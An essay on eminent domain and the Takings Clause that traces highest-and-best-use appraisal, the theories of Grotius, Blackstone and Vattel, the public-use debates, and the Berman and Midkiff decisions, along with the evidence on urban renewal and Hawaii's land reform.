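# Highest and best use in eminent domain and takings law: when may a better use justify taking property?

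## Eminent domain and the two roles of highest and best use

Eminent domain is the power of a state to take private property without the owner's consent. It matters when an owner refuses to sell land that someone else wants for another, often more productive, use. Ordinarily the owner's refusal is final, but in the United States a government may override it if the taking is for a public use and the owner receives just compensation. By default, just compensation is the property's fair market value, which is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither has to make the deal.

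Some takings raise few questions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause* gives the example of a house standing where a government wants to widen a road or build a courthouse. In most hard cases, the next user is another private party, as in an Illinois dispute over a parking lot.

In 1998 the Gateway racetrack in southwestern Illinois wanted more parking. A metal recycler that employed 80 to 100 people and shredded nearly 100,000 cars a year owned the 148.5 acres next door. The recycler dug clay and dirt from the tract to cover its landfill, planned to extend the landfill onto it later, and would not discuss a sale. Gateway asked the Southwestern Illinois Development Authority, an agency the state legislature had created to promote development in two counties, to take the land and transfer it to the racetrack. According to Justice Garman's opinion (2002) in *Southwestern Illinois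 Development Authority v. National City Environmental, L.L.C.*, Gateway paid a $2,500 application fee, put down $10,000 toward a commission of 6 to 10 percent of the purchase price, and agreed to cover the agency's costs, including the price of the land. The recycler twice refused the agency's offer of $1 million. A trial court then provisionally set compensation at $900,000 and gave the agency title, and the agency deeded the land to Gateway the same day.

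The recycler appealed and won. The Illinois Supreme Court sided with the agency in 2001, but it reheard the case and ruled for the recycler in 2002.

### The power and its limits

Lawyers call the use of eminent domain condemnation, whatever the condition of the property. The body that takes the property is the condemning authority, a term that in Minnesota Statutes' *117.025 Definitions* (2025) covers any "person or entity with the power of eminent domain". A legislature can delegate the power to a city, to an agency like the one in Illinois, or to a private firm that builds pipelines. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) reports that the US Supreme Court held in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021) that even state-owned land was not immune from such delegated power.

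A federal agency begins a taking by filing a case in court. If it also files a declaration of taking and deposits its estimate of the price, it can take the land immediately and argue about the amount later.

The US Constitution limits the power of eminent domain but does not expressly grant it. The limit is the Takings Clause, at the end of the Fifth Amendment, which reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation" (National Archives, *The Bill of Rights*). In *Kohl v. United States* (1875), the Supreme Court inferred the power from this clause, reasoning that a ban on taking property without compensation implies that the government may take it with compensation. States also have the power, and the Court applies the same limits to them through the Fourteenth Amendment.

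A government may not take land for a purely private use, even if it pays in full. But federal courts largely leave the meaning of public use to legislatures, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) five of the nine justices accepted economic development as a public use.

### What an appraiser means by the phrase

"Highest and best use" is a term from land appraisal, where it is used to determine how much the government owes the owner. Buyers pay for what land could become as well as for what it is, so a fair price must reflect the land's most valuable realistic use, even if the owner has never tried it. Justice Butler wrote for the Supreme Court in *Olson v. United States* (1934) that the payment depends on all the uses for which the land is suitable, to the extent that demand for them affects its market value.

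The highest and best use of a property is the reasonably probable, lawful, physically possible and financially feasible use that gives it its highest value. Kendrick and Masterman (2024), two property lawyers writing for colleagues who prepare expert witnesses, turn the definition into four tests:

- Is the use lawful under the zoning and other rules in force on the valuation date? If it is not, is there a reasonable probability of getting the permit or the rezoning?
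- Can the land physically take it, given its size, shape, frontage, access and any wetlands?
- Is it financially feasible? The return has to justify the cost of getting there, including demolition and the cleaning up of contamination.
- Of the uses that are left, which gives the land the highest value?

The legal and physical questions come before the financial ones, since there is little point in calculating the profit from a building that is prohibited or impossible to build.

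Under the *Uniform Appraisal Standards for Federal Land Acquisitions* (2016), the Department of Justice applies the same four tests when federal agencies take land. The appraiser presumes that the existing use is the best one, because owners normally put their land to its most valuable use. Anyone who argues otherwise in court has to prove it. In a 2016 case involving the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, an appeals court refused to treat land as a hotel site because there was no evidence of talks with a hotel chain, no market study showing demand for rooms, and no sales of similar land to hotel developers.

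"Best" has no moral content here. It means the use for which the market would pay most, and a federal appraiser may not add anything for habitat or for the preservation of a landscape unless private buyers compete for land on that account. (Kendrick and Masterman, who also cover state practice, are less strict. They think conservation can sometimes qualify, if the owner has market or other evidence of its value.)

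The appraiser must also normally ignore the use that the government plans for the land. For example, if the only demand for gravel in the district comes from the new highway, the appraiser cannot value land in the highway's path as a quarry.

*Olson* shows how much this can affect compensation. Under a treaty with Britain, the United States had to acquire the right to flood the Minnesota shore of the Lake of the Woods, which straddles the Canadian border. The owners offered to prove that raising the lake created storage for hydroelectric power worth more than $1 million a year, and they wanted to be paid for their land's share of that value. Olson claimed $16,563 for about 55 acres. The trial judge told the jury to leave out reservoir value, the jury awarded him $490, and the Supreme Court upheld the result. Butler reasoned that no private buyer could have put the reservoir together. There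 were about 850 parcels with more than 775 owners, plus hundreds more owners in Ontario and some 40 Indian reservations on the Canadian side, and neither country could condemn land in the other. Without a possible private buyer, there was no market for the land as a reservoir, so the government did not have to pay for that use.

### A house and an apartment builder

Suppose a house is worth $250,000 as a home, but apartment builders would pay $400,000 for the lot, after allowing for the cost of demolishing the house. If a government takes the property by eminent domain, how much must it pay the owner?

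The appraiser values the property twice, once with the house on it and once as if the land were vacant. A builder would have to pay to demolish the house, so the land is worth more to a builder without it. If the zoning allows apartments, the lot is large enough, the rents would cover the costs, and there is evidence that builders are bidding $400,000, then apartments are the highest and best use and the owner receives that amount.

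The owner's compensation depends on the facts. If the zoning allows only single houses and there is no reasonable prospect of a change, the owner gets $250,000. If buyers would see a 50 percent chance of rezoning, they might offer something near the midpoint, $325,000, less a discount for the wait. If no private builder wants the lot and the idea of apartments comes only from the government's own project, the owner again gets $250,000.

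In the simple case, the rule gives the owner $400,000, but that does not mean the builder may have the lot. The owner would get the same sum if the city took the land for a fire station. If no condemning authority had a public use for the lot, the owner would keep the house and get nothing. The appraiser uses the builder's bid only as evidence of a price.

### Better use as a reason for taking

In politics, people use the phrase, or the idea behind it, to argue that the government should take property *because* someone else would use it better. A forced transfer on that ground is a better-use transfer. An appraisal cannot justify such a transfer, but an audience might think it does, because "The highest and best use of this lot is apartments" sounds like a judgment about what should happen to the lot. An appraiser makes that statement as a step in calculating a payment.

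The borough of Paulsboro, New Jersey, made an unusually pure version of this argument in 2003, when it classified 63 acres of largely vacant wetlands as in need of redevelopment, a step toward taking them, because their unimproved condition made them "not fully productive". The owner sued. In *Gallenthin Realty Development v. Borough of Paulsboro* (2007), Chief Justice Zazzali wrote for a unanimous court, as JURIST's *New Jersey high court limits scope of eminent domain* (2007) reported. The court held that the state constitution authorizes redevelopment only of "blighted" areas, those that as a whole are stagnant and unproductive, and that land is not blighted merely because it could produce more. It is hard to see a limit to Paulsboro's standard, since the $250,000 house and every other property not put to its highest and best use are also not fully productive.

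The Illinois court faced the same difficulty. It accepted that economic development is an important public purpose, and that a new parking lot would shorten queues and make crossing the road safer. But the public would have no right to park there without paying Gateway, and Gateway could have built a garage on its own land. Its general manager conceded that having the agency take the recycler's tract was much cheaper. Garman answered the argument that a bigger racetrack would bring growth by quoting a 1903 decision: "incidentally, every lawful business does this." That seems right, because if growth alone were enough, any thriving firm could ask for its neighbor's land.

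The burden of proof also differs between the two roles. An owner who wants to be paid for a lot's value as an apartment site has to bring market evidence. A condemning authority that cites the same use to justify taking the lot has a much lighter burden in federal court, where judges generally apply rational-basis review and uphold a taking that is rationally related to a legitimate aim. State courts can require more, as these two did.

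### Whether the transfer is a gain

Still, the argument from better use has some merit, because if the lot is worth $250,000 to the owner and $400,000 to the builder, transferring it to the builder creates a surplus of $150,000. Economists have two standard ways of describing such a gain.

A Pareto improvement leaves someone better off and no one worse off. If the builder pays $300,000, the transfer is a Pareto improvement because the owner gains $50,000 and the builder gains $100,000. It is also a Pareto improvement at the appraiser's figure of $400,000, where the owner gains the full $150,000 and the builder breaks even.

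A Kaldor–Hicks improvement is easier to achieve. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change counts as a gain if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Suppose the builder gets the lot for nothing. The owner loses $250,000 and the builder gains $400,000. Because the builder could fully compensate the owner and keep $150,000, this is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement of the same size as before, even though the owner has lost a house and received nothing. The Takings Clause prevents this outcome by requiring the government to pay the owner.

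But an owner who valued the house at $250,000 would have sold it for $400,000 without any help from the state. Force matters only when the owner refuses to sell. The owner may be bluffing for a better price, in which case the surplus is real. Or the house may be worth $450,000 to that owner, for reasons no buyer would pay for. A forced sale at $400,000 then costs the owner $50,000 and gains the builder nothing, so it fails even the Kaldor–Hicks test. According to a legal digest from the National Academies Press, the Supreme Court has admitted that market value leaves out this kind of loss. Every figure the appraiser can observe is therefore the same as in the case where the transfer was a clear gain.

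A dispute over taking one house is an instance of a much more general claim that those who would use a thing better may sometimes take it against its holder's wishes. If better use can justify taking a house, when could it justify taking what humanity holds?

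## The sovereign's superior right: Grotius, Blackstone and the ban on taking from A to give to B

The name "eminent domain" comes from Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist who published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625. Grotius was writing about peace treaties, and he asked whether a king who has to hand a town to the enemy to end a war can give away the houses and fields his subjects own there.

In the chapter *On the Public Faith, by Which War is Concluded*, Grotius argued that the state has a right over its subjects' property that ranks above their own, which he called *dominium eminens*. The state may use the property, destroy it or transfer it to someone else, provided that this serves the public good and that it compensates the owner from public funds. The owner contributes to the compensation like everyone else. If a town of 100 equal taxpayers takes a field worth 1,000 guilders from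 one of them, each pays 10. A state that cannot afford to pay may still take the property, but it still owes the owner, who can claim compensation once it has the money.

Grotius distinguished this power from a right that private people have in extreme necessity. In *The General Rights of Things*, an earlier chapter of the same work, he reasoned that people originally held the world in common, and that when they divided it they kept a right to use one another's things in an emergency. For example, Xenophon's Greek soldiers badly needed ships and seized passing vessels, but they kept the cargoes safe for the owners and fed and paid the crews. A person in need must try every other remedy first, and has no claim against an owner whose need is just as great. Grotius did not hold the state to these limits, and let it take property whenever the public good was at stake, even without an emergency.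 He gave no test for the public good, and much of the later law of public use is an attempt to supply one.

Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist writing in 1673, limited the power to national emergencies. He also distinguished it from taxation, which spreads the cost of government over everybody. Eminent domain falls on whoever owns what the crisis requires, so Pufendorf wanted the state, as far as it could, to refund whatever the owner had given up beyond a fair share of the common burden.

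The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel based the power on the purpose of the state. In *Of Nations or Sovereign States*, the opening chapter of *The Law of Nations*, Vattel (1758) defined a nation as a society of people who unite to promote "their mutual safety and advantage by their combined strength". Such a society needs a public authority to direct its members toward that end. Later in the book, he concluded that this authority may dispose of members' property when public safety requires it. If the treasury cannot compensate the owner, the citizens have to contribute, much as merchants share the loss when a captain throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save the ship.

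### Blackstone's forced sale

William Blackstone, the English judge who wrote the *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769), started from the owner's right. He wrote that the law's regard for private property is so great that it will not authorize the least violation of it, "not even for the general good of the whole community". In his example, no person or group may build a new road across someone's land without the owner's consent, even if the road would be extremely useful. Blackstone thought it dangerous to let a private person, or even a court, decide what the common good requires.

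But Blackstone added that the legislature may compel the owner to sell, provided it fully indemnifies him. The public then acts like one individual bargaining with another, except that the owner cannot refuse. Blackstone's famous sentence therefore bans takings by anyone except the legislature. He was also stricter about compensation than Grotius, who let the state pay late.

In his *Kelo* dissent (reprinted by FindLaw), Justice Clarence Thomas argued from this passage that if the public acts like an individual buyer, it should buy as individuals typically do, for its own use. That goes further than Blackstone did. Blackstone's example was a road, which satisfies almost any definition of public use, and the passage is about who may force a sale and at what price.

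### Why a state would have such a right

A neighbor who wants the land for a road has no right to force a sale. Why should a state have one?

One answer is that eminent domain is an old property right that the state never gave up. On this view, a people or its ruler first acquired the whole territory, and individuals then acquired parcels of it on the understanding that the community could take them back. In an essay for Liberty Fund, Eric Mack finds the historical premise in Grotius, and Vattel presumed that owners held their land with this reservation. The main objection is that this view leaves no reason for compensation, since someone who takes back their own property does not normally owe its value. Grotius also did not treat a king as the owner of his subjects' land. He said that Pharaoh's purchase of all the land in Egypt gave him a right in addition to the one he held as sovereign.

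A different answer relies on consent. People can bind themselves through representatives, and the legislature represents everyone in the community, including the owner. When it orders a sale, the owner has agreed to it, at least indirectly. John Locke reasoned this way about taxes in the 1680s, counting the majority's consent as each person's own, and the same reasoning would explain why Blackstone trusted only the legislature. But the owner has just refused to sell, and may have voted against everyone who supported the taking. A defender can appeal to an earlier agreement, as Grotius did when he claimed that the people who first formed society intended private interests to give way to the public good. It is much less plausible that they agreed to give up their homes whenever someone else could use the land more profitably.

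According to the argument from necessity, a state exists to secure certain things for its members, such as defense and passable roads, and must have the means to provide them. It cannot provide some of them if any single owner may refuse to sell, so it may override the refusal. This argument does not depend on an old title or on the owner's agreement to the particular sale. It seems to me the best argument for a road through a mountain pass, but it permits only what the state really needs. If a road could go around a farm at a modest cost, it is hard to call the farm necessary. Necessity also does not explain why the owner should be paid, and American governments often owe nothing when they destroy property in an emergency, for instance to stop a fire.

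In all three arguments, the state acts on behalf of a political community in dealing with that community's own members. Grotius called a kingdom a trust that the sovereign holds for the benefit of the people, and he held that the king could not cede a province without the consent of both its inhabitants and the whole nation. Membership also explains the duty to pay compensation. The Spanish jurist Fernando Vázquez had argued that a state owes its subjects nothing for losses in war, because the laws of war permit them. Grotius replied that those laws govern relations between enemies, whereas subjects are united in one cause and ought to share the losses it brings. An outsider who wants the land has no earlier title to it, no authority to consent for the owner and no responsibility for the owner's safety, and so cannot use any of these arguments.

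### From A to B

American judges derived the ban on taking from A to give to B from the argument about consent. *Calder v. Bull* (1798) arose after the Connecticut legislature set aside a court's ruling on a will and ordered a new hearing. The side that lost the second hearing went to the Supreme Court, which upheld the legislature's act. But Justice Samuel Chase wrote that some acts would not deserve the name of law, even if no constitution expressly forbade them. One of his examples was a law that takes property from A and gives it to B. He wrote that it would be "against all reason and justice" for a people to trust a legislature with that power, so nobody may presume that they have.

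Chase's remark did not decide the case, and Justice James Iredell objected that judges have no fixed standard of natural justice by which to strike down a statute. The remark still became one of the most quoted in American property law. Later courts made the rule stricter, so that the government may not take A's property simply to benefit B, even if it pays A in full. Justice Stevens treated this as settled in his majority opinion in *Kelo*.

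Stevens thought it equally clear that a state may take land for a railroad company that must carry all comers. The railroad is also private, so the new owner's identity cannot distinguish the two cases. Some hold that the public must have a right to use the property, while others hold that a public benefit is enough and have often cited the mill acts.

### What the mill acts prove

A water mill needs a dam, and the pond behind the dam may flood a neighbor's land upstream. Under ordinary property law, the neighbor could object. Many early American states passed mill acts, which let the mill owner build the dam and flood the land in return for a payment. The neighbor lost the use of the land to another private person, whether or not the payment was acceptable.

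If states with public-use clauses allowed this, perhaps "public use" always included private projects that help the economy. Thomas replied that the earliest acts covered grist mills, which ground grain for the public and, like the railroad, had a legal duty to serve everyone. Only later in the nineteenth century did states extend the acts to factories that the public had no right to use, and state courts disagreed about whether they could. The acts also may not have involved eminent domain at all. In *Head v. Amoskeag Manufacturing Co.* (1885), the Supreme Court upheld New Hampshire's act as a way of settling the competing rights of landowners along a stream, and on that view we can learn very little about public use from the acts.

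The mill acts are only part of Thomas's historical case. *Justice Thomas' Kelo Dissent* (2007) divides the case into three connected arguments, beginning with the text. In Samuel Johnson's dictionary, the main meaning of "use" was the act of employing a thing. Johnson also gave a looser sense, close to "help" or "convenience", but Thomas noted that the word appears elsewhere in the Constitution only in its narrow sense, as when certain duties are reserved "for the Use of the Treasury". The framers wrote "general Welfare" when they meant something broader.

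Thomas also noted that the common law dealt with harmful uses of land through nuisance suits, so it did not need eminent domain for that purpose. Early states, he added, took land mostly for roads, canals, ferries and parks. He concluded that a government may take property only if it will own the property or the public will have a legal right to use it. Stevens objected that this test is hard to apply because courts would have to decide how much of the public must have access and at what price. Thomas answered that it is far easier to apply than the majority's own rule, which requires judges to decide whether a project has a purely private purpose.

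I find the argument from the text fairly strong and the argument from practice weaker. As Thomas acknowledged, states made the early takings under their own constitutions, and the federal government did not use eminent domain itself until late in the nineteenth century. Those state takings are therefore indirect evidence of what the Fifth Amendment meant in 1791.

### Ditches, mines and the western constitutions

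Many originalists, who interpret a constitution by its meaning at adoption, think the more important date for the states is 1868, when the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment. Maureen Brady, in *Debates Over “Public Use” in the State Constitutional Conventions* (2025), studied how delegates debated private takings as they wrote state constitutions in the decades around that date. The delegates were often farmers or miners, and they usually wanted the takings for ditches.

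At California's convention, a farmer named John Hitchcock complained that in his flood-prone district "one individual can block up a country of ten or fifteen thousand acres" by refusing to let a drain through. The convention rejected his proposal. A lawyer there warned that everyone would use the power to get a neighbor's property. Colorado had already allowed takings for *private* use if they were for certain roads, reservoirs and ditches. Idaho went further in 1889 and declared a long list of projects to be public uses, ending with any other use necessary to develop the state's resources fully. One Idaho opponent said nobody could make him sell property worth less than $50 "even for $500" if he did not see fit. Utah rejected a private-use clause in 1895, partly for fear of endangering its bid for statehood.

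Ilya Somin, a law professor and a leading critic of *Kelo*, discussed this evidence in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Historical Evidence Showing that the Public Use Clause* (January 2026). Somin argued that exceptions for drains and mines would have been unnecessary if "public use" already covered private projects with public benefits. Colorado's wording supports this argument because it treats a private ditch as an exception to a ban on takings for private use. The Illinois debate also supports it, since delegates openly wanted to override court decisions against such takings.

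But people also write things into constitutions to settle doubts, and state courts were divided. In 1876 California's highest court refused to let a gold mine take land for a ditch and flume, while Nevada's upheld a taking for a mine on the ground that public use meant public benefit. Idaho's wording could have changed the law or stated what its supporters thought the law already was. Because the Supreme Court had held in 1833 that the Takings Clause did not bind the states, many delegates were not trying to interpret it. Somin's conclusion is stronger than Brady's findings support. Brady herself considers the evidence mixed and does not think it would have changed the result in *Kelo*.

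Brady sees a possible middle ground in the debates. Some delegates would accept a public benefit as a public use, but only if the project needed that particular land. The Nevada court reasoned similarly that a mine has to be where the ore is, whereas the builder of a hotel or theater can choose another site if an owner refuses to sell. In *Clark v. Nash* (1905), the US Supreme Court let a Utah farmer widen an irrigation ditch across a neighbor's land because the farm would otherwise have been worthless, but it declined to approve every taking that might help develop a state's resources. Under this test, a builder who wanted a house lot for apartments would have to show why the apartments could not go somewhere else.

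## Public use as the removal of a harm: Berman v. Parker and Hawaii v. Midkiff

As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Kelo*, many state courts in the mid-nineteenth century defined "public use" as use by the public, but that definition lost ground. When the Court began applying the Takings Clause to the states at the end of the century, it required only a public purpose, which could be any legitimate public aim, even if the public never used the property. In *Clark v. Nash*, the Court allowed a taking that the narrower definition would have forbidden, for a ditch that carried water to one man's farm and that the public had no right to use.

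The old test was abandoned partly because it was hard to apply, as Stevens later argued against Thomas. It also gave poor results. An irrigation ditch might make a dry valley habitable but fail the test because only the farmers along it could use it. A hotel would pass because it admits anyone who can pay, though few people would let a hotelkeeper take a neighbor's house. By 1923, in a case about a highway, the Court accepted that an improvement could be a public use even if only a small part of the community directly enjoyed it.

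The old test had excluded at least some takings, but it was less clear which takings the new one excluded. Before *Kelo*, the Court addressed that question mainly in *Berman*, which concerned slum clearance in Washington, D.C., and *Midkiff*, which concerned land reform in Hawaii.

### The department store on Fourth Street

In 1945 Congress passed a law for rebuilding the slums of Washington, D.C., where it had the powers of a state legislature. A planning commission would draw up a plan for an area, and the city's commissioners would hold a hearing and approve it. A new agency would then acquire the land, using eminent domain if owners refused to sell. The agency would transfer the land for streets and schools to public bodies and sell or lease the rest, preferably to private developers, on terms that required buyers and tenants to follow the plan.

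The first project was Area B, in Southwest Washington. According to surveys cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berman v. Parker* (1954), 64.3 percent of the dwellings there were beyond repair and another 18.4 percent needed major repairs. About 58 percent had outside toilets, 60 percent had no bath, and 29 percent had no electricity.

Area B also contained a department store, which *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington) identifies as Max Morris's. Nobody lived in it, and the University of Maryland School of Law's *Judge Simon E. Sobeloff, 1894-1973* describes it as well maintained. Its owners accepted that a government might take property to clear a slum, but they objected to losing a sound shop to another private business so that planners could have a "better balanced, more attractive community". The trial court had some sympathy with them and interpreted the law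 to let the agency condemn only what it reasonably needed to clear or prevent slums. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that limit.

Justice William Douglas reasoned that Congress had the police power over Washington, the general authority a state has to protect health, safety, morals and welfare. He read welfare broadly enough to include making the capital beautiful. In his view, once an aim falls within the police power, eminent domain is a means of achieving it, and the legislature may also choose the means. Congress could therefore use private developers if it thought they would do the work better. Judges had an "extremely narrow" role, because a legislature's declaration of the public interest is "well-nigh conclusive".

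Douglas justified taking the store by relying on the planners' theory that slums are caused by overcrowding, outdated street patterns, and a lack of parks, light and air. No owner can fix a bad street plan by repairing one building, and a city that demolishes only the worst houses may soon have a slum again, so the planners concluded that the area had to be planned as a whole. Douglas accepted that this would mean taking some property that was "innocuous and unoffending" in itself. He thought integrated plans would suffer greatly if each owner could escape by proving that their own building was sound.

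That explains why planners might need authority over the whole area, but not why they needed this store. The planners wanted shopping centers as well as homes, and the program could even let some owners buy back their property if they redeveloped it according to the plan. The store may have been in the way of a new street, or it may have been possible to keep it, but Douglas did not ask. He left the project's boundaries and the need for any particular tract to the legislature, whereas the Nevada judges who had allowed a taking for a mine cared a good deal about whether the mine could go elsewhere.

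### What counts as blight

Berman gave great importance to blight, a legal finding that an area is so run down that it harms the public. The word comes from plant disease, and Douglas also used the language of disease when he wrote that planners feared the area would revert to a slum "as though possessed of a congenital disease".

Congress had not defined "slums" or "blighted areas". It had defined substandard housing conditions, but left the commissioners to decide whether dilapidation, overcrowding, poor sanitation or similar problems endangered the public's health, safety, morals or welfare. Douglas considered this standard precise enough. He also let the agency clear places that "tend to produce slums", so officials could base a finding of blight on a prediction.

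The houses in Area B were in poor condition, but a blight standard that depends on officials' opinion and looks to the future can also reach property in much better condition. Paulsboro relied on this kind of law when it tried to condemn wetlands that were "not fully productive". By the middle of the twentieth century, "blight" was also a widely understood euphemism for Black neighborhoods, according to a history quoted in *The Truth About Midkiff Justifies Kelo's Reversal* (Saxer, 2025).

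### Leased land in Hawaii

Thirty years after *Berman*, the Court applied the same reasoning to land that nobody considered run down. Hawaii's early settlers did not own land privately. A high chief controlled it and assigned it to lesser chiefs, who governed the people farming it. Repeated attempts to divide the land in the nineteenth century left most of it with a few owners. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the state legislature found in the mid-1960s that the federal and state governments owned almost 49 percent of the state's land and that 72 private owners held another 47 percent. On Oahu, the most urban island, 22 landowners held 72.5 percent of the titles.

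Thousands of families in Hawaii owned a house but leased the land under it. The legislature blamed concentrated ownership for distorting the housing market and inflating land prices. The landowners said they leased because they would owe heavy federal taxes if they sold. In 1967 the legislature addressed this problem by authorizing the state to condemn the land, which would make the sale involuntary and the tax consequences less severe.

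Under the resulting Land Reform Act, tenants could start the process if they lived on single-family lots in a tract of at least five acres. Once 25 eligible tenants had applied, or the tenants on half the lots if that was fewer, the Hawaii Housing Authority could hold a hearing. If it found that a purchase would serve the law's public purposes, it could take the landlord's title at fair market value and sell each lot to the household living there. Nobody could buy more than one lot. The authority could lend buyers up to 90 percent of the price, but in practice the tenants supplied all the money.

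The trustees of a large estate sued, and a federal appeals court agreed that the law was "a naked attempt" to take A's property and give it to B. The judges thought that a government had to possess and use the land at some stage, but here the tenants stayed in their homes while title passed to them. They also thought that a state legislature deserved less deference than Congress.

The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that courts examine a taking's purpose, not its mechanics, and that state legislatures are as capable as Congress of deciding what the public needs. The clause does not forbid a compensated taking that is "rationally related to a conceivable public purpose".

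A legislature can easily satisfy that test. It only has to show that it could rationally have believed its law would work, because O'Connor held that federal courts should not conduct "empirical debates over the wisdom of takings". She kept the ban on taking property from A simply to benefit B. But a legislature that wants to favor someone can usually name a public benefit too, so the ban has little force unless judges look behind the stated purpose.

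O'Connor's account of the market failure shows how lenient the test was. She thought it rational to presume that the market had failed when enough tenants were willing but unable to buy their lots at a fair price. But people are often willing to pay a fair price for something its owner wants to keep. Twenty-five applications show only that there are buyers and a reluctant seller. To show an abuse of market power, one would also want evidence that the large owners were restricting the supply of land to raise its price, or could do so.

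### Did the takings end a harmful use?

O'Connor herself read the two decisions more narrowly when she dissented in *Kelo*. On her reading, the existing use of the property harmed the public in both cases, through extreme poverty in Washington and extreme wealth in Hawaii, and the taking served the public by ending that harm. This would limit what counts as a public purpose. A government could take a house that was spreading disease, but it could not take a sound one just because apartments would be worth more.

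The store on Fourth Street is the obvious difficulty for the view that Berman rests on removing a harm. The store harmed nobody, and Douglas assumed as much when he upheld the taking.

A defender of the narrower reading can reply that the harm belonged to the area. Each building may be tolerable while the whole, with its alleys and missing sewers, is not. This reply has some force, but the result then depends on where officials draw the boundary, and under *Berman* judges are not supposed to review that choice. The store is part of a slum if officials group it with the houses behind it, but a good shop near a slum if they draw the line one street over.

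A better reply compares the store to a sound house that firefighters pull down to stop a fire. The house is harmless, but destroying it prevents a harm. If the new streets and parks had to go through the store, the same was true of the store. But the comparison holds only if taking the store was necessary, and the agency did not have to prove that it was. Under the harm-removal reading, such an owner can be sure only that the project as a whole aims to end some harm. That would still stop a city from condemning a thriving neighborhood to make it richer, but it would not protect an owner whose sound building lies inside a bad district.

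Even a requirement that the taking remove a harm is hard to find in Douglas's opinion in Berman. He allowed the government to pursue beauty and spaciousness for their own sake, and a healthy street harms no one by being plain. O'Connor later attributed the problem to "errant language" in Berman and Midkiff.

The Hawaii case fits this reading in a different and rather strained way. The use of the land did not change, because the same families went on living in the same houses. If there was a harm, it came from the pattern of ownership, to which each lease contributed a little. Ending the leases removed that harm only if concentrated ownership had caused Hawaii's high prices.

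### What happened to people and prices

Area B had 5,012 residents when the agency began its work, and 97.5 percent of them were Black. The plan required at least a third of the new dwellings to be low-rent, at no more than $17 a room per month. Douglas described how miserable it was to live in the old housing, but he did not discuss where the residents would live during the rebuilding or whether they could afford to return.

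Other cities cleared land under a federal urban renewal program, and Collins and Shester (2013) measured its effects in *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States*. They could not just compare cities that received a lot of money with cities that received little, because declining cities may have been more likely to apply. But a city could join only after its state had passed a law allowing it to, and some states acted years later than others. Collins and Shester used these delays as an instrumental variable, a source of differences in funding that works somewhat like an experiment if it is unrelated to how the cities would otherwise have grown.

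Collins and Shester estimated that the program raised incomes, property values and population by economically significant amounts, and found that changes in the cities' demographic makeup did not explain the gains. Their estimates also suggested improvements in employment and poverty, but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

This is the best evidence here in favor of slum clearance, and it should count against the view that urban renewal was simply a waste. It is much weaker evidence about forced sales, because the estimates cover the whole program, which also paid for repairing buildings, completing city plans and enforcing building codes. The figures are also for entire cities, so they can hide large losses. If a city of 100,000 clears the homes of 5,000 people, who crowd into worse rooms across town, while most other homes gain value, the city's typical property value goes up. That may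 well be a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, but the 5,000 are worse off unless someone compensates them.

What Works Growth's *How to evaluate estate renewal*, which assesses the study, makes a similar criticism about displacement between neighborhoods. It adds that the demographic checks would not have detected richer households replacing poorer ones of the same ethnic and educational background, and that the results are more favorable than is typical for this kind of policy.

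Hawaii's law expanded land ownership among homeowners, as intended. *The Political Economy of Urban Land Reform in Hawaii* (La Croix, Mak and Rose, 1995) reports that Honolulu had about 22,000 single-family homes on leased land in the mid-1960s and fewer than 5,000 such lessees in 1991. The paper attributes the growth of leasing partly to legal constraints on land sales by large owners, which gives some support to the landlords' claim that they had reasons other than market power for refusing to sell.

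Housing in Honolulu remained expensive after the reform. La Croix's *New Perspectives on Honolulu's High Housing Prices* put the median price of a single-family home there at $700,000 in 2015, when only three US cities were more expensive. This does not prove that the reform failed, since prices might have risen further without it. La Croix also pointed out that homes in Hawaii were already more expensive than those in the mainland states in 1950, well before the reform. Comparing Honolulu with 40 large urban areas, Rose and La Croix found that natural and institutional limits on the supply of land play an important role in housing prices. La Croix told Civil Beat's *Living Hawaii* (2015) that Honolulu has the smallest natural supply of land of any US metropolitan area and that regulation limits it further.

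Selling a family the ground under its own house does not relieve such a shortage. In 2019 some state lawmakers even proposed building new leasehold apartments on public land, with prices capped at $300,000, as UHERO's *Is Leasehold Housing Built on Government Land a Solution to Unaffordable Housing* describes. The median condominium then cost $415,000.

### Better use or less power

The Hawaiian reform was not obviously a transfer to a better use, since nobody expected the tenants to use the land differently. One could still make an economic case for it, because a family whose lease is running out has less reason to replace the roof, and ownership would restore that incentive. Rather than rest the decision on this argument, O'Connor compared the law to measures several states took after the Revolution to abolish the feudal burdens that great proprietors had placed on land. The complaint in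 both cases was that a few owners could dictate terms to everyone else.

Dispersing power over land can justify a transfer even when no one else would use the land better. Suppose a landlord manages 10,000 lots perfectly. The tenants still depend on one person's decisions, and a legislature might reasonably want to change that even if the lots were then managed less efficiently. Concern about power can also weigh against a transfer that would improve the land's use, as when the largest landowner on an island would make the most profitable use of a small farm. Hawaii's limit of one lot per buyer makes sense only if the aim is to disperse ownership.

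But the power argument depends on who holds the power, which is open to dispute in Hawaii. The private landlord most affected was the Bishop Estate, which owned 15.5 percent of Oahu and accounted for more than half of the conversions the law targeted. A Hawaiian princess, Bernice Pauahi Bishop, had left the land in trust in 1884 to educate Native Hawaiian children, with instructions to sell only if necessary. Saxer points to a brief in which the Office of Hawaiian Affairs told the Court that the tenant associations in the case represented affluent people with expensive homes in Honolulu's best neighborhoods. O'Connor cited the same brief for its history of land tenure but did not mention the children the trust was meant to educate.

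A charitable landlord can have market power, and the estate received compensation that it could spend on its schools. Even by the brief's account, losing the land might not cripple the schools at once. Still, it is strange to describe the transfer as taking power from the strong when the federal and state governments together owned more than half of Oahu. The state alone owned nearly 15 percent, almost as much as the estate, and the legislature could have offered some of that land to new homeowners without condemning anything.

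## Taking land for private industry: Michigan's Poletown decision and its reversal in Hathcock

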